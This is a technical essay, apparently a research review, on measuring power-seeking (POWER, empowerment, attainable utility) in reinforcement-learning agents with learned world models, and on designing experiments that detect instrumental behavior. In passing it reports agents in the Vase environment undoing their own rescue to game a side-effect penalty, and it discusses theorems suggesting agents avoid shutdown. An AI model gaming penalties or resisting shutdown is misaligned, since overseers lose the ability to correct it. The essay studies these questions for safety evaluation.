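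Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, add two conditions. First, the distance from a state to the same state paired with any action must be zero, because the agent can choose any action. By the triangle inequality, the state is then no farther from the goal than the state paired with its best action. Second, the distance to the goal from a state paired with an action must agree with the distances from the states that may follow. They prove that the method finds the optimal distances if the recordings include every state and action and the network fits perfectly.

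In a maze with random teleportation, their agent reached 29.3% of its goals, compared with 8.6% for Wang and colleagues' method and 4.1% for a purely contrastive one. A simpler method without a quasimetric reached 44.4%. Longer journeys remain hard, and in a giant maze for a simulated humanoid, Myers and colleagues' success rate was 6.3%. The method in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) raised it to 26.5% by learning from several steps at once. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) reports results that match or beat earlier quasimetric methods on the same benchmark.

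These experiments test whether agents reach goals, not whether the learned distances are accurate, and an agent with accurate distances can still fail because of a poor policy. But with success rates this low, I would trust a learned reachability score much more for nearby goals than for distant ones.

### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Estimating attainable utility requires values for reward functions other than reaching a state. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made an early attempt to estimate these values from a learned representation. They tested the AUP penalty in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life and introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive, and the agent can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for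 building gray patterns or removing red ones, while green patterns have no effect on its reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

The first AUP gridworlds had dozens of states, but SafeLife has billions, so an agent would need far too much experience to learn the values of a reward that assigns each state its own random number. Turner and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to reduce each image to a single number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward, without choosing what it should represent.

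Training took five million steps:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random to collect images for the autoencoder.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learned action values for the auxiliary reward.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task with a penalty for changing those values. The weight of the penalty rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

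| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Build patterns, cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A single arbitrary reward evidently captured some of what the agent could damage, but how much is less certain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 27.8%. A version that replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of pixels did little to reduce side effects on three tasks, but removed 48% of them on the task with random cells.

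On the first task, Turner and colleagues also varied the size of the latent space (1, 4, 16 or 64 dimensions) and the number of auxiliary rewards (1, 2, 4 or 8). More dimensions usually meant more side effects. Rewards based on more dimensions were harder to learn, so the value networks probably became less accurate.

Using more than two rewards also gave poor results, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that one was enough because optimal values for different rewards rise and fall together, but they don't explain why adding more did harm. Part of the reason may be that the latent space kept its default single dimension while they varied the number of rewards. Each extra reward was therefore a copy of the first, at most multiplied by a positive constant, so it added another value network with its own errors but no new goal.

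With more dimensions, each reward was a weighted sum of the latent numbers, with random weights between 0 and 1. Because all the weights were positive, no reward increased when a latent number fell. If the latent numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally, two of these rewards have a correlation of about 0.75. Drawing the weights symmetrically around 0 would give a more varied set of goals for a power score.

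### Planning for random rewards

No one appears to have published a POWER score estimated in a learned latent space, but the tools for one exist. The most direct method gives the planner many random goals and records how well it can achieve each one in imagination:

1. Draw m random reward functions R_i on the latent space, and use the same ones for every state under comparison.
2. Encode the current state as z_0. For each R_i, let the planner search for the actions that earn the most reward over the next H steps according to the world model.
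3. Add up the discounted rewards along the best plan, R_i(z_0) + γ R_i(z_1) + … + γ^H R_i(z_H), and call the total V_i.
4. Subtract the present reward R_i(z_0), rescale, and average:

POWER ≈ (1/m) × the sum over i of (1 − γ) / (γ (1 − γ^H)) × [ V_i − R_i(z_0) ]

The extra factor 1 − γ^H makes the weights of the H future steps add up to 1. As H grows, this factor approaches 1, which recovers the original formula. Many planners look only a short way ahead. With γ = 0.99 and H = 25, 78% of the weight in full POWER belongs to steps beyond the horizon. The estimate then describes a much more short-sighted agent, unless the experimenter trains a value function for each reward to estimate the value of those later steps.

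The choice of reward functions matters more in a latent space than in a gridworld. An independent reward for every latent vector would be impossible to plan for, because the model could not use one vector's reward to predict its neighbor's. A practical alternative is R_i(z) = w_i · φ(z), where φ(z) is a list of features, such as the standardized latent vector, and w_i is a list of random weights with mean 0. Any fixed course of action then earns 0 on average, so a dead end scores 0 instead of 1/2.

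Linear rewards of this kind can express only some goals. Suppose the agent can enter a dark, medium or bright room, and the only feature is brightness, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight on brightness makes the bright room best, and a negative weight makes the dark room best. If the weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the agent's POWER is therefore 0.80 with or without access to the medium room, even if that room is a workshop. If each room's reward were instead drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, access to the medium room would raise POWER from 2/3 to 3/4. To capture the workshop's value, the experimenter would need a feature that distinguishes workshops, or a nonlinear reward such as the output of a random neural network.

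A weak planner makes POWER look too low. Sommer and Schilling compared planners that shared a world model and a learned measure of progress. In their harder test of moving between two rooms, a standard planner that samples many plans and refines the best reached the goal 49% of the time, while their own learned planner reached it 94% of the time in the same environment. The underestimate may also be larger for some goals than others, since a plan that requires fetching a key first is harder to find than a walk across the room.

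The standard planner used 9,000 rollouts per decision. Scoring 100 states with 1,000 rewards would therefore take 900 million rollouts, even with only one plan for each reward in each state. The learned planner used nine rollouts per decision, which would reduce the total to 900,000. However, it was trained to reach goals and would need retraining for random rewards.

Model errors can also raise the score, because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and the model has often overestimated that plan's reward. If 100 plans are each worth 0.5 and the predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest prediction will be about 0.63. This inflation is larger in states with more plans, so it can be mistaken for option value. To remove it, the experimenter can run the chosen plans in the simulator and average the rewards they earn. That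 average estimates what the planner can achieve, and it can exceed optimal POWER over the same horizon only through sampling error.

### Values for many rewards from one network

Another approach takes less compute and learns what the agent's behavior leads to without fixing a reward in advance. A policy's successor features are the discounted totals of each feature it will collect. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its successor features. A new reward then needs only new weights, provided the network has also learned a good policy for it. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the guarantee of an optimal policy covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. The medium-bright workshop is therefore a problem for this approach too.

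Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced forward–backward representations in 2021, which learn the features as well. In 2025, Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues used the approach to control a simulated humanoid. The starting point is the successor measure, which gives the discounted time a policy will spend in each state. With it, one can calculate the policy's value for any reward by multiplying the time in each state by the reward there and adding up the results. Since a table for every pair of states would be enormous, two networks approximate it as a product:

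discounted time in s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

F describes the futures that result from taking action a in state s and then following policy z, and B describes the state s′. Each returns a list of d numbers, perhaps 100. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the policy for a reward r is given by z_r, the average of B(s) r(s) over recorded states, and the optimal action value is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. This value is exact for any bounded reward if the product of F and B is exact and each policy is optimal for its own z. With only d numbers, the value is approximate.

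The approximation rules out the usual prior of independent uniform rewards. Over a million recorded states, the random differences between rewards nearly cancel in the average that defines z_r. Every draw then looks almost like the same constant reward, and every state gets a POWER of about 1/2. It is better to draw z directly, say from a normal distribution, and work out which reward it stands for. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* gives the formula R_z(s) = B(s) · C⁻¹z, where C is the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the recorded states. The estimate then takes four steps:

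1. Train F and B on experience without rewards, and freeze them.
2. Draw m codes z_i and calculate the present reward R_i(s) for each.
3. Estimate the optimal value of the state as V_i(s), the highest F(s, a, z_i) · z_i over the available actions.
4. Subtract the present reward, rescale and average:

POWER(s) ≈ (1/m) × the sum over i of ((1 − γ) / γ) × [ V_i(s) − R_i(s) ]

Before using this formula, the experimenter should check whether the code starts counting discounted time at the present step or the next. If it starts at the next step, V_i already leaves out the present reward and only needs to be multiplied by 1 − γ. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reward is 0 now and 1 at every later step. The correct score is 1, but applying the full formula to a value that starts at the next step gives 1.11, more than the highest reward available.

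Scoring 100 states with 1,000 codes takes 100,000 evaluations of F per available action and no rollouts, but errors are harder to notice. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how training on fixed recordings can produce errors for actions outside the data. Taking the highest value over actions then favors actions whose values the network overestimates, just as choosing the best imagined plan favors overestimated plans.

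*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that earlier forward–backward methods did worse on small datasets with little variety, and describes a version with conservative value estimates. These estimates could distort a power score in the other direction. If the recordings rarely show the agent holding a key, the network may undervalue the key. Running a sample of the policies in the simulator, with and without the key, would reveal both kinds of error and measure the power the agent can actually use.

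## How do the world model's representation and errors change the scores?

A power score depends on how someone describes the environment's states, so it can change even when the environment doesn't. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes a critic's example of a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. The critic argues that if the state includes the blog's text, every state has the same POWER.

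For example, suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right. In the dead end, neither button does anything. In the free state, one button keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the neighboring state. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 in the dead end and 2/3 in the free state.

If every state also includes a log of all the buttons the agent has pressed, one press in the dead end leads to either "dead end, left" or "dead end, right", and n presses lead to one of 2^n states. The same is true in the free state. Each of these states has its own independent reward, so the agent faces a tree of new rewards with the same shape in both places, and POWER must be equal. An agent that looks one step ahead gets the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average, and an agent that gives equal weight to the next two steps gets about 0.69.

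A log of past actions affects reachable-state counts and empowerment in the same way. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent able to sense all its past actions can tell every action sequence apart by its result. With two buttons, its n-step empowerment is therefore n bits everywhere, including at the dead end.

However, the log only has this effect if it keeps recording the agent's choices whatever happens to the agent. If shutdown disconnects the buttons from the log, a shut-down agent has only one possible future and its POWER is 1/2 again, while a running agent still has a branching tree ahead of it. An environment in which the agent can lose its influence therefore never becomes a uniform tree. Changing the prior so that rewards depend only on the agent's location also restores the original scores, because the log's contents then don't affect reward.

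Turner answers in the post that the MDP isn't a matter of opinion, because the game's dynamics determine it once someone has fixed the encoding of states and actions. For example, if the "game over" screen in Pac-Man were really 5 googolplex different end states, most goals would favor getting caught by a ghost, but that is a false claim about how the agent encodes the screen. Turner's argument seems right, but someone still has to choose the encoding, and two reasonable choices can give different scores, so a score depends on the encoding as well as the environment.

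A learned world model learns its description of the state during training. Recurrent models update their latent state from both the latest action and the latest observation, so the latent vector may contain something like a record of past actions. To test for this, an experimenter can bring the simulator to the same state through two different action sequences and compare the latent vectors.

### Merged, split and stretched states

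Suppose the agent can enter either of two rooms and must then stay there. The table shows its scores under four descriptions of the rooms. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

| How the model describes the rooms | Count | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state per room | 2 | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| Both rooms merged into one state | 1 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
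| Ten states per room, for a dial the agent sets on entering | 20 | 4.32 | 0.952 |
| 100 states per room, for random patterns of leaves outside the window | 200 | 1.00 | 0.516 |

Merging the rooms lowers all three scores, and splitting them by something the agent controls raises all three. Splitting them by random noise raises the count but leaves empowerment unchanged, because the agent can't choose the pattern. Splitting by noise also lowers POWER, because each room's reward is now an average over 100 patterns, and those averages hardly differ between the rooms.

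Attainable utility is more stable if the experimenter fixes the goals in advance. With one goal for each room, the dial and the leaves don't change the score. But if the model represents both rooms with the same latent state, no reward function on the latent space can distinguish the two goals. A resource tally has the same weakness, because a probe cannot recover a count that the latent vector doesn't contain.

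Merging can also raise the score of the weaker position. Suppose a key is so small in the camera image that the model doesn't represent it, and the agent was holding the key in half of the recordings. The model then predicts that the locked door will open half the time. For a single push, the score is 0.32 bits with or without the key, the same as for the stiff door. The true values are 1 bit with the key and 0 without it. If the model also keeps no record of failed attempts, it predicts that an agent that keeps pushing will eventually get through. A very far-sighted agent then has an estimated POWER of 2/3 even without the key.

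A world model with low prediction error can still merge different states, because a model that represents fewer differences has less to predict. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model whose training normally includes a term that keeps latent vectors spread out. Without this term, the vectors collapsed together. Prediction error five model steps ahead fell by a factor of about 10,000, but the planner's success rate also fell on every task.

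Stretching the latent space doesn't affect exact POWER with independent rewards, because that measure ignores distances, but it can reverse the ranking of states under estimators that use them. Suppose a linear-channel estimate of empowerment has noise and an action budget both fixed at 1. At a doorway, the agent has one channel with a singular value of 3, which gives 1.66 bits. In a hall, it has two channels with singular values of 2, which together give 1.58 bits. If a retrained model makes every latent vector twice as long, the hall ranks higher, with 3.17 bits to the doorway's 2.60.

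Doubling the vectors has the same effect as quadrupling the action budget. Salge and colleagues describe a similar reversal for a pendulum. The hanging position had low empowerment with a low budget but became a local peak with a higher one, and an agent that sought empowerment stayed there instead of swinging up. Garg and colleagues make the scale less arbitrary by training distances in their latent space to match the logarithm of the discounted time a skill will spend in each state.

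Discrete codes have no scale, but the placement of their boundaries can also change the scores. In another of Salge and colleagues' examples, an agent moves along a line by 0.2 at a time and the experimenter rounds its position to a whole number. From 1.5 it can reach positions that round to 1 or 2, but from 1.0 every move leads to a position that rounds to 1. The agent therefore seems to have more empowerment at 1.5, though the line is the same everywhere.

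### Choosing which differences to represent

Ideally, the latent space would omit the leaves outside the window and keep whatever affects the agent's control. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that training an agent to maximize empowerment tends to produce such a representation. As in SEE, a classifier has to recover the agent's skill from a starting state and a later state, but here the two states have separate encoders. The forward encoder, used for starting states, groups states that offer the same control over the future. The backward encoder, used for later states, groups states that give the same evidence about which skill the agent used.

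Suppose a door is open or locked at random when the agent arrives. Whether it is open doesn't reveal which skill brought the agent there, so the backward encoder gives the two cases the same representation. The forward encoder separates them, because an open door gives the agent more control.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the best skills can ignore any feature that the agent cannot influence and that doesn't affect what it can influence. Encoders that keep only the necessary information also ignore such features. To test this, the researchers added noise that the agent could not affect to a maze, a simulated four-legged robot task and images of a kitchen. The learned vectors varied roughly 1,000 times more with the relevant variables than with the noise.

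The two encoders are not interchangeable, however. In one small MDP, the agent could go to either of two states with identical futures. When the researchers forced the classifier to treat these states alike, as a forward encoder would, measured empowerment fell from 1 bit to 0, even though the agent still had the same choice. A representation that groups states only by their futures is therefore unsuitable for testing whether two outcomes are different. Bastankhah and colleagues also give an environment in which even the two encoders together lose information relevant to control.

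Training for control doesn't remove the dial or the action log, because the agent controls both. Removing them takes a criterion that refers to goals. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) propose one in *What Is Worth Representing*. Their criterion, representational empowerment, measures how reliably an agent can change its own future model by editing it. In their experiments, an edit counts only if it changes which goals the agent achieves when it plans with the model.

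In the first experiment, 70 people had to work out how flasks in an alchemy game affected one another. At each step, they chose a coarse, medium or fine measurement. Finer measurements distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium most often (43% of the time), as representational empowerment predicted, and those who chose it more often achieved slightly more goals.

Simulated agents then had to learn similar causal rules. When they used representational empowerment to choose the measurement and ordinary empowerment to choose the experiment, their accuracy on new tasks was 0.70 (1 is perfect). When they used ordinary empowerment for both choices, their accuracy was 0.12. Ordinary empowerment favored the finest measurement, whether or not it was the most reliable, because the score grows with the number of values a measurement can distinguish. An experimenter who picks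 the latent space with the highest average empowerment would run into the same problem.

In a third experiment, a language model proposed concepts for solving gridworlds, and the method kept those that made new goals achievable. In one game, agents with the selected concepts solved 47% of new levels, compared with 3% when they kept every reliable proposal. But nearly all failed on a level that required placing objects next to each other, because no practice goal had involved a relation between two objects. A latent space chosen this way has the same limitation as a hand-picked auxiliary reward set.

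### Futures that exist only in the model

A planner's search favors plans that the model overestimates, and it can find options that don't exist. Suppose the agent is locked in a room, but the model wrongly predicts that one unusual sequence of moves will take it through the wall into the next room. This error raises the reachable-state count from 1 to 2, empowerment from 0 to 1 bit and POWER from 1/2 to 2/3. Random rollouts would rarely include that sequence, but a planner searching for a way into the next room may well find it. Such errors raise the scores of confined agents most, because an agent that can already enter the next room gains nothing from a nonexistent route into it.

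*A Plan or an Adversarial Example* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often planners exploit errors in latent world models. The experiments used the standard planner, which samples many plans and refines the best ones, in this case those with the smallest predicted distance to the goal. In one task, the agent had to get through a door between two rooms. The plan worked on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

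Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Those goals were reachable, so the errors only made the agent fail at some of them. Experimenters measuring power also run the search on goals that may be unreachable. If the world model wrongly predicts a route to one of these, the score includes an option the agent doesn't have.

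On the door task, the model's own predictions were little help in identifying plans that would fail. Comparing predicted distances picked out the failed plan from a random pair of one failed and one successful plan 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. A separate network, which inferred the sum of the actions between consecutive predicted states, was more useful. When the planner penalized plans whose actions didn't match that sum, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%.

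Errors can also build up over time. If each step adds 0.01 to the error in the predicted reward, the total error is 0.55 after 10 steps and 2.1 after 20. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error in total reward that grows in this way, with the square of the horizon. Actual growth can be much slower. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a latent model's error was 6.6% of the error from forecasting that nothing will move after 5 environment steps, and 18.9% after 75.

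Averages like these can hide errors at the moments that matter most for power. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) replaced some of the imagined steps in predicted Atari games with real ones. Replacing the steps around rewards and endings removed a median of 70% of the error in total reward, while replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%. The predicted images at those events were no worse than at other steps. Picking up a key or falling into lava also takes only a step or two, so a model might predict nearly every frame well and still get the agent's options wrong.

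A world model's errors can make predicted rewards too low or too high. In a simple road-crossing game, one of Liu and Tang's models produced only 9% of the real reward events, while a different type of model trained on the same data produced 94%. In a boxing game, another model predicted an average total reward of 6.67 when the true figure was 2.31, mostly because of errors at times when no real reward event occurred.

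Some large errors hardly affect a power score. Min and colleagues restored the same simulator state many times, ran 300 different action sequences from it and compared the results with the model's predictions. They split the error into a part shared by all the sequences and a part that differed between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed led to a better choice of plans than correcting only the shared part. In a separate study of another model, the shared part mattered more for planning on two tasks, so neither part is always more important.

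A power score depends more on the differences between predicted outcomes than on the model's total error. If the model shifts every outcome by the same amount, a linear-channel estimate of empowerment stays the same, because the outcomes are as far apart as before. POWER with random linear rewards also stays the same on average, because the shift raises the value of as many goals as it lowers. An experimenter should therefore report the error in the differences between outcomes separately from the total. *VPFlow* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on total latent error. In its maze task, the agent whose model had the larger latent error usually had the smaller error in predicted value.

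### Power according to the simulator, the agent and the evaluator

Experimenters who compute a power score from a learned model have to say whose model it is. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own approximation of it, which depends on the quality of its world model. If an evaluator trains a separate model, the empowerment computed from that model is a third quantity.

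Suppose the agent is in the lobby and holds a key to one room. The agent's model includes the key, but it also represents a door painted on the wall as a real door that the agent can open. The evaluator's model doesn't include the key. The same reward prior applies to the actual environment and both models.

| Source of the score | Rooms the agent can enter | POWER | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
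| Simulator | 1 | 0.667 | What could the agent achieve? |
| Agent's model | 2 | 0.750 | What options does the agent's planner take into account? |
| Evaluator's model | 0 | 0.500 | What would the evaluator expect the agent to be able to achieve? |

An evaluator needs the first score to judge what an agent could do if deployed. The second is more useful for explaining the agent's choices. A detour to the painted door gives the agent no true power, but its planner may have chosen the detour because of the extra options in the agent's model. The third is a substitute for the simulator's score when the evaluator has no simulator or when running it for every state is impractical. If the evaluator trains a model on the agent's own recordings, the two models may share the same errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is correct.

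### Checking the score

An easy way to check whether the ranking of states depends on arbitrary features of the latent space is to multiply every latent vector by an invertible matrix, or shuffle the labels of discrete codes, and adjust the rest of the model so that its predictions stay the same. If the ranking changes, it depends on those features. Swapping the names of two actions shouldn't change the ranking either.

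Using several models helps find false options. A passage through a wall is less likely to be real if only one of five separately trained models predicts it. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that planning with a group of learned models worked about as well as planning with the true dynamics, with scores of −177 against −184 on a pendulum and 159 against 151 on balancing a pole on a cart. But those tasks are simple, and models trained on the same faulty data may all make the same mistake. In Tian and colleagues' door task, the planner exploited recorded positions that didn't match the images.

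The most direct check is to replay the imagined options in the simulator, which works for counts as well as for POWER and skills. The experimenter runs the plan for each supposedly reachable state and counts the distinct states the agent actually reaches. Tian and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 problems and running the plan after every round of the search to see whether further planning makes the results worse.

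The experimenter can find options that the model has missed by running varied action sequences in the simulator and checking whether the model predicts their different outcomes, as Min and colleagues did. Replaying the model's plans cannot reveal these options.

A low score can also come from the planner. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that every prediction was correct. The planner still looked only five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the robot closest to the target. Its success rate on 16 robot tasks fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. With the learned model, the rate for the farther targets was 40%, so a better model would hardly have helped.

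The experimenter can train the world model on a small version of the environment and compare its scores with exact scores computed from the environment's rules. If the rules are unknown, the experimenter can estimate them by counting how often each action in a state led to each later state, as *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* did. The experimenter can also add a useless dial or a flickering background to the environment, train the model again, and measure how much each estimate changes when the agent's useful options stay the same.

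## What must an experiment control before a high score shows instrumental behavior?

An agent can have a high power score without having done anything to raise it. It may have started at a junction, or someone else may have unlocked a door. An agent that walks across a building to fetch a key may only be doing what its task requires, or it may value keys for their own sake. To show instrumental behavior, an experiment has to rule out these explanations.

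### Scoring a whole run

All the measures so far score states, but behavior is a sequence of states and actions. Suppose someone offers the agent in the lobby three different keys, one per step and without warning. The agent takes all three, then uses one to enter a room whose door locks permanently behind it. With uniform rewards, its POWER rises with each key, as before, and then falls back to its starting value. The table compares this run with two in which the agent takes only the key it needs. The area is POWER minus its starting value, summed over all steps.

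| Run | POWER at each step | Change from start to end | Peak gain | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes three keys | 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80, 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Takes one key | 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Takes one key and waits | 0.50, then 0.67 five times, 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The change from start to end is zero in every run. Harris expects this rise and fall from an agent with a single goal, and a score for the final state cannot detect it. The peak gain identifies the agent that took three keys. The area is highest for the agent that took one key and lingered, so area fairly compares only runs of similar length.

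If the task was to enter that room, the agent needed one key. Subtracting the peak of the most direct successful run leaves a surplus of 0.13, the part of the gain that the task doesn't explain.

The example uses unannounced offers because POWER already includes anything the agent could go and get. Suppose instead that the lobby holds a single key, which takes one step to pick up and opens one room. If rewards depend only on the agent's location, POWER is 1/2 + γ/6 before the agent takes the key and 2/3 afterwards. Taking the key raises POWER from 0.58 to 0.67 at γ = 0.5, but only from 0.665 to 0.667 at γ = 0.99.

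In general, if every state's reward averages 1/2, one step can multiply the expected excess of POWER over 1/2 by at most 1/γ, because the earlier score already included the option of taking that step. At γ = 0.99, the expected excess can rise by at most about 1%. Larger jumps come from luck or from events missing from the model of the environment. Harris agreed with a reader that, by this definition, babies would have more POWER than adults, because every decision in a finite life closes off some options.

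A far-sighted agent's POWER therefore barely changes while it gathers tools, but drops when it permanently loses the chance to take them. If the agent walks past the hook without taking the key and can't return, its POWER falls to 1/2, while an agent that took the key still has 2/3. This difference is the same at every discount factor. Comparing the agent's POWER after its choice with what it would have been after the alternative is more informative than comparing its POWER before and after the choice.

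### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines for side-effect penalties, and the problems they found also affect power scores.

Comparing the current state with the starting state attributes every change since the start to the agent, even changes it didn't cause. As described earlier, this baseline led some agents in the Sushi environment to take the dish off the belt before the human could eat it, although they could have reached their goal just as fast without touching it. A power score with this baseline would credit an agent with a large gain if a janitor happened to unlock three doors.

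Another option is to compare the agent's state with the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This solved the problem in the Sushi environment but caused a new one in the Vase environment, where a vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent that saves it keeps being penalized for the difference. Under several of the penalties, agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

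An experimenter who compared only the final state with this baseline would conclude that such an agent had changed nothing. Adding up the differences at every step overstates the agent's effect, because it counts a single early action again at each later step.

The stepwise baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing, so each action counts once. None of the penalties with this baseline led to offsetting. But a direct comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore let both versions of the world run on with the agent idle, and compare the discounted averages. For a power score P, the average is

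(1 − γ) × the sum over k of γ^k × P(state after k idle steps)

If the vase breaks after two idle steps and this lowers power by 0.1, the measured loss at γ = 0.9 is 0.081. An agent can use its world model to simulate these idle steps, provided the model predicts their effects accurately.

But doing nothing is sometimes a strange baseline. A car on a winding road would crash if the driver did nothing, so ordinary steering would look like a large gain in power. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but say that such defaults are hard to define for all tasks at once. An experimenter who has set the task can define one more easily, such as the most direct route to the goal. Comparing the agent's behavior with that default then measures the surplus directly.

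### When more power is a detour

Even a surplus doesn't show that gaining power was a good way to pursue the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues prove this with an environment in which an agent can go north or northeast. Going north lets it reach any of three places to stay, while going northeast lets it reach only two of them. With uniform rewards and a discount factor approaching 1, POWER is 3/4 after going north and 2/3 after going northeast. Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going northeast for the other 2/3.

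The additional place matters only when it is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. It then beats the next-best place by 0.25 on average, which raises POWER by 1/12. Otherwise, going north is a detour to a place the agent could have reached sooner. Unlike the share of goals for which an action is optimal, POWER averages the size of the gains.

An experiment therefore needs separate calculations of the expected POWER after each action and the best action for each goal in the sample. If north is the best action for a third of the goals, an agent that goes north for exactly those goals is simply choosing well. If it went north for 60% of the goals, it would be giving up reward in many cases, either because it values power for its own sake or because it plans badly.

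### What the theorems predict about real agents

Such experiments matter more because theorems cannot tell us how real agents behave. Tarsney thinks prediction works best for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Having it would help with nearly every goal, so most agents that maximize expected utility would give something up or take some risk to get it.

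Predictions are weaker when each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney gives an example with ten possible outcomes and two positions the agent could hold. In the first, which we call the veto, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine remain equally likely. In the second, which we call the boost, the agent can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

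| Agent's goal | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Get one good outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The position an agent prefers depends on whether its goals are easy or hard to satisfy, so we can't predict its choice without knowing something about those goals. An experiment should therefore include goals of both kinds. It should also report how close the environment comes to offering near-absolute power, because agents that pass up a small amount of power might still take near-absolute power if they could.

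Thorstad argues that even a means useful for nearly every goal may not tempt an agent. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter. An experiment in which getting the key takes only one step cannot show whether an agent would harm someone to get it.

Thorstad's strongest argument against predicting behavior by counting reward functions is the Dreamland problem. Suppose designers replace an agent's shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers so many options that, by Turner and colleagues' theorem, entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If counting reward functions predicts what real agents do, designers can make them harmless by building a Dreamland.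 If it doesn't, because agents would regard all the sheep as much the same, a similar count gives no reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

This seems to refute predictions based only on the number of states. One could use a prior that gives all the sheep states the same reward, but then the prediction depends on the prior, which has to reflect the goals that training produces. An experimenter can also build a small Dreamland and test whether agents with varied goals enter it more often than an ordinary dead end. If they don't, any measure that ranks it highly is counting differences that don't matter to them.

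### The key experiment

We can turn the key example into a test. A planning agent with a learned world model earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, discounted by γ per step. On the way it passes a key, which takes one step to pick up. Further on, there is a door that is locked with probability p. The agent learns whether the door is locked only when it gets there, and it can't go back for the key.

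If the goal is n steps away and beyond the door, an agent without the key can expect (1 − p) × γ^n, and an agent with the key gets γ^(n+1). Taking the key is therefore better if

p > 1 − γ

At γ = 0.9, the agent should take the key if the door is locked more than 10% of the time. The threshold is 1% at γ = 0.99 and 50% at γ = 0.5.

The experimenter then creates matched versions of the building that differ only in whether the key is useful. The table shows the behavior we would expect from an agent that treats the key as a means and from one that likes keys enough to use a step to get one.

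| Version of the building | Uses the key as a means | Likes keys |
|---|---|---|
| Key fits, door locked 25% of the time, γ = 0.9 | takes it | takes it |
| The same, with γ = 0.5 | leaves it | takes it |
| Key fits no door, γ = 0.9 | leaves it | takes it |
| Door always open, γ = 0.9 | leaves it | takes it |
| Goal in front of the door, γ = 0.9 | leaves it | takes it |

Taking the key in the first version is weak evidence of instrumental behavior, since both agents do it. Stronger evidence would be an agent that takes the key often in the first version and rarely in all the others, with the switch near p = 1 − γ. Taking fitting and useless keys at similar rates would count against instrumental behavior. A version in which the door is always locked adds little, because any agent that can do the task must take the key.

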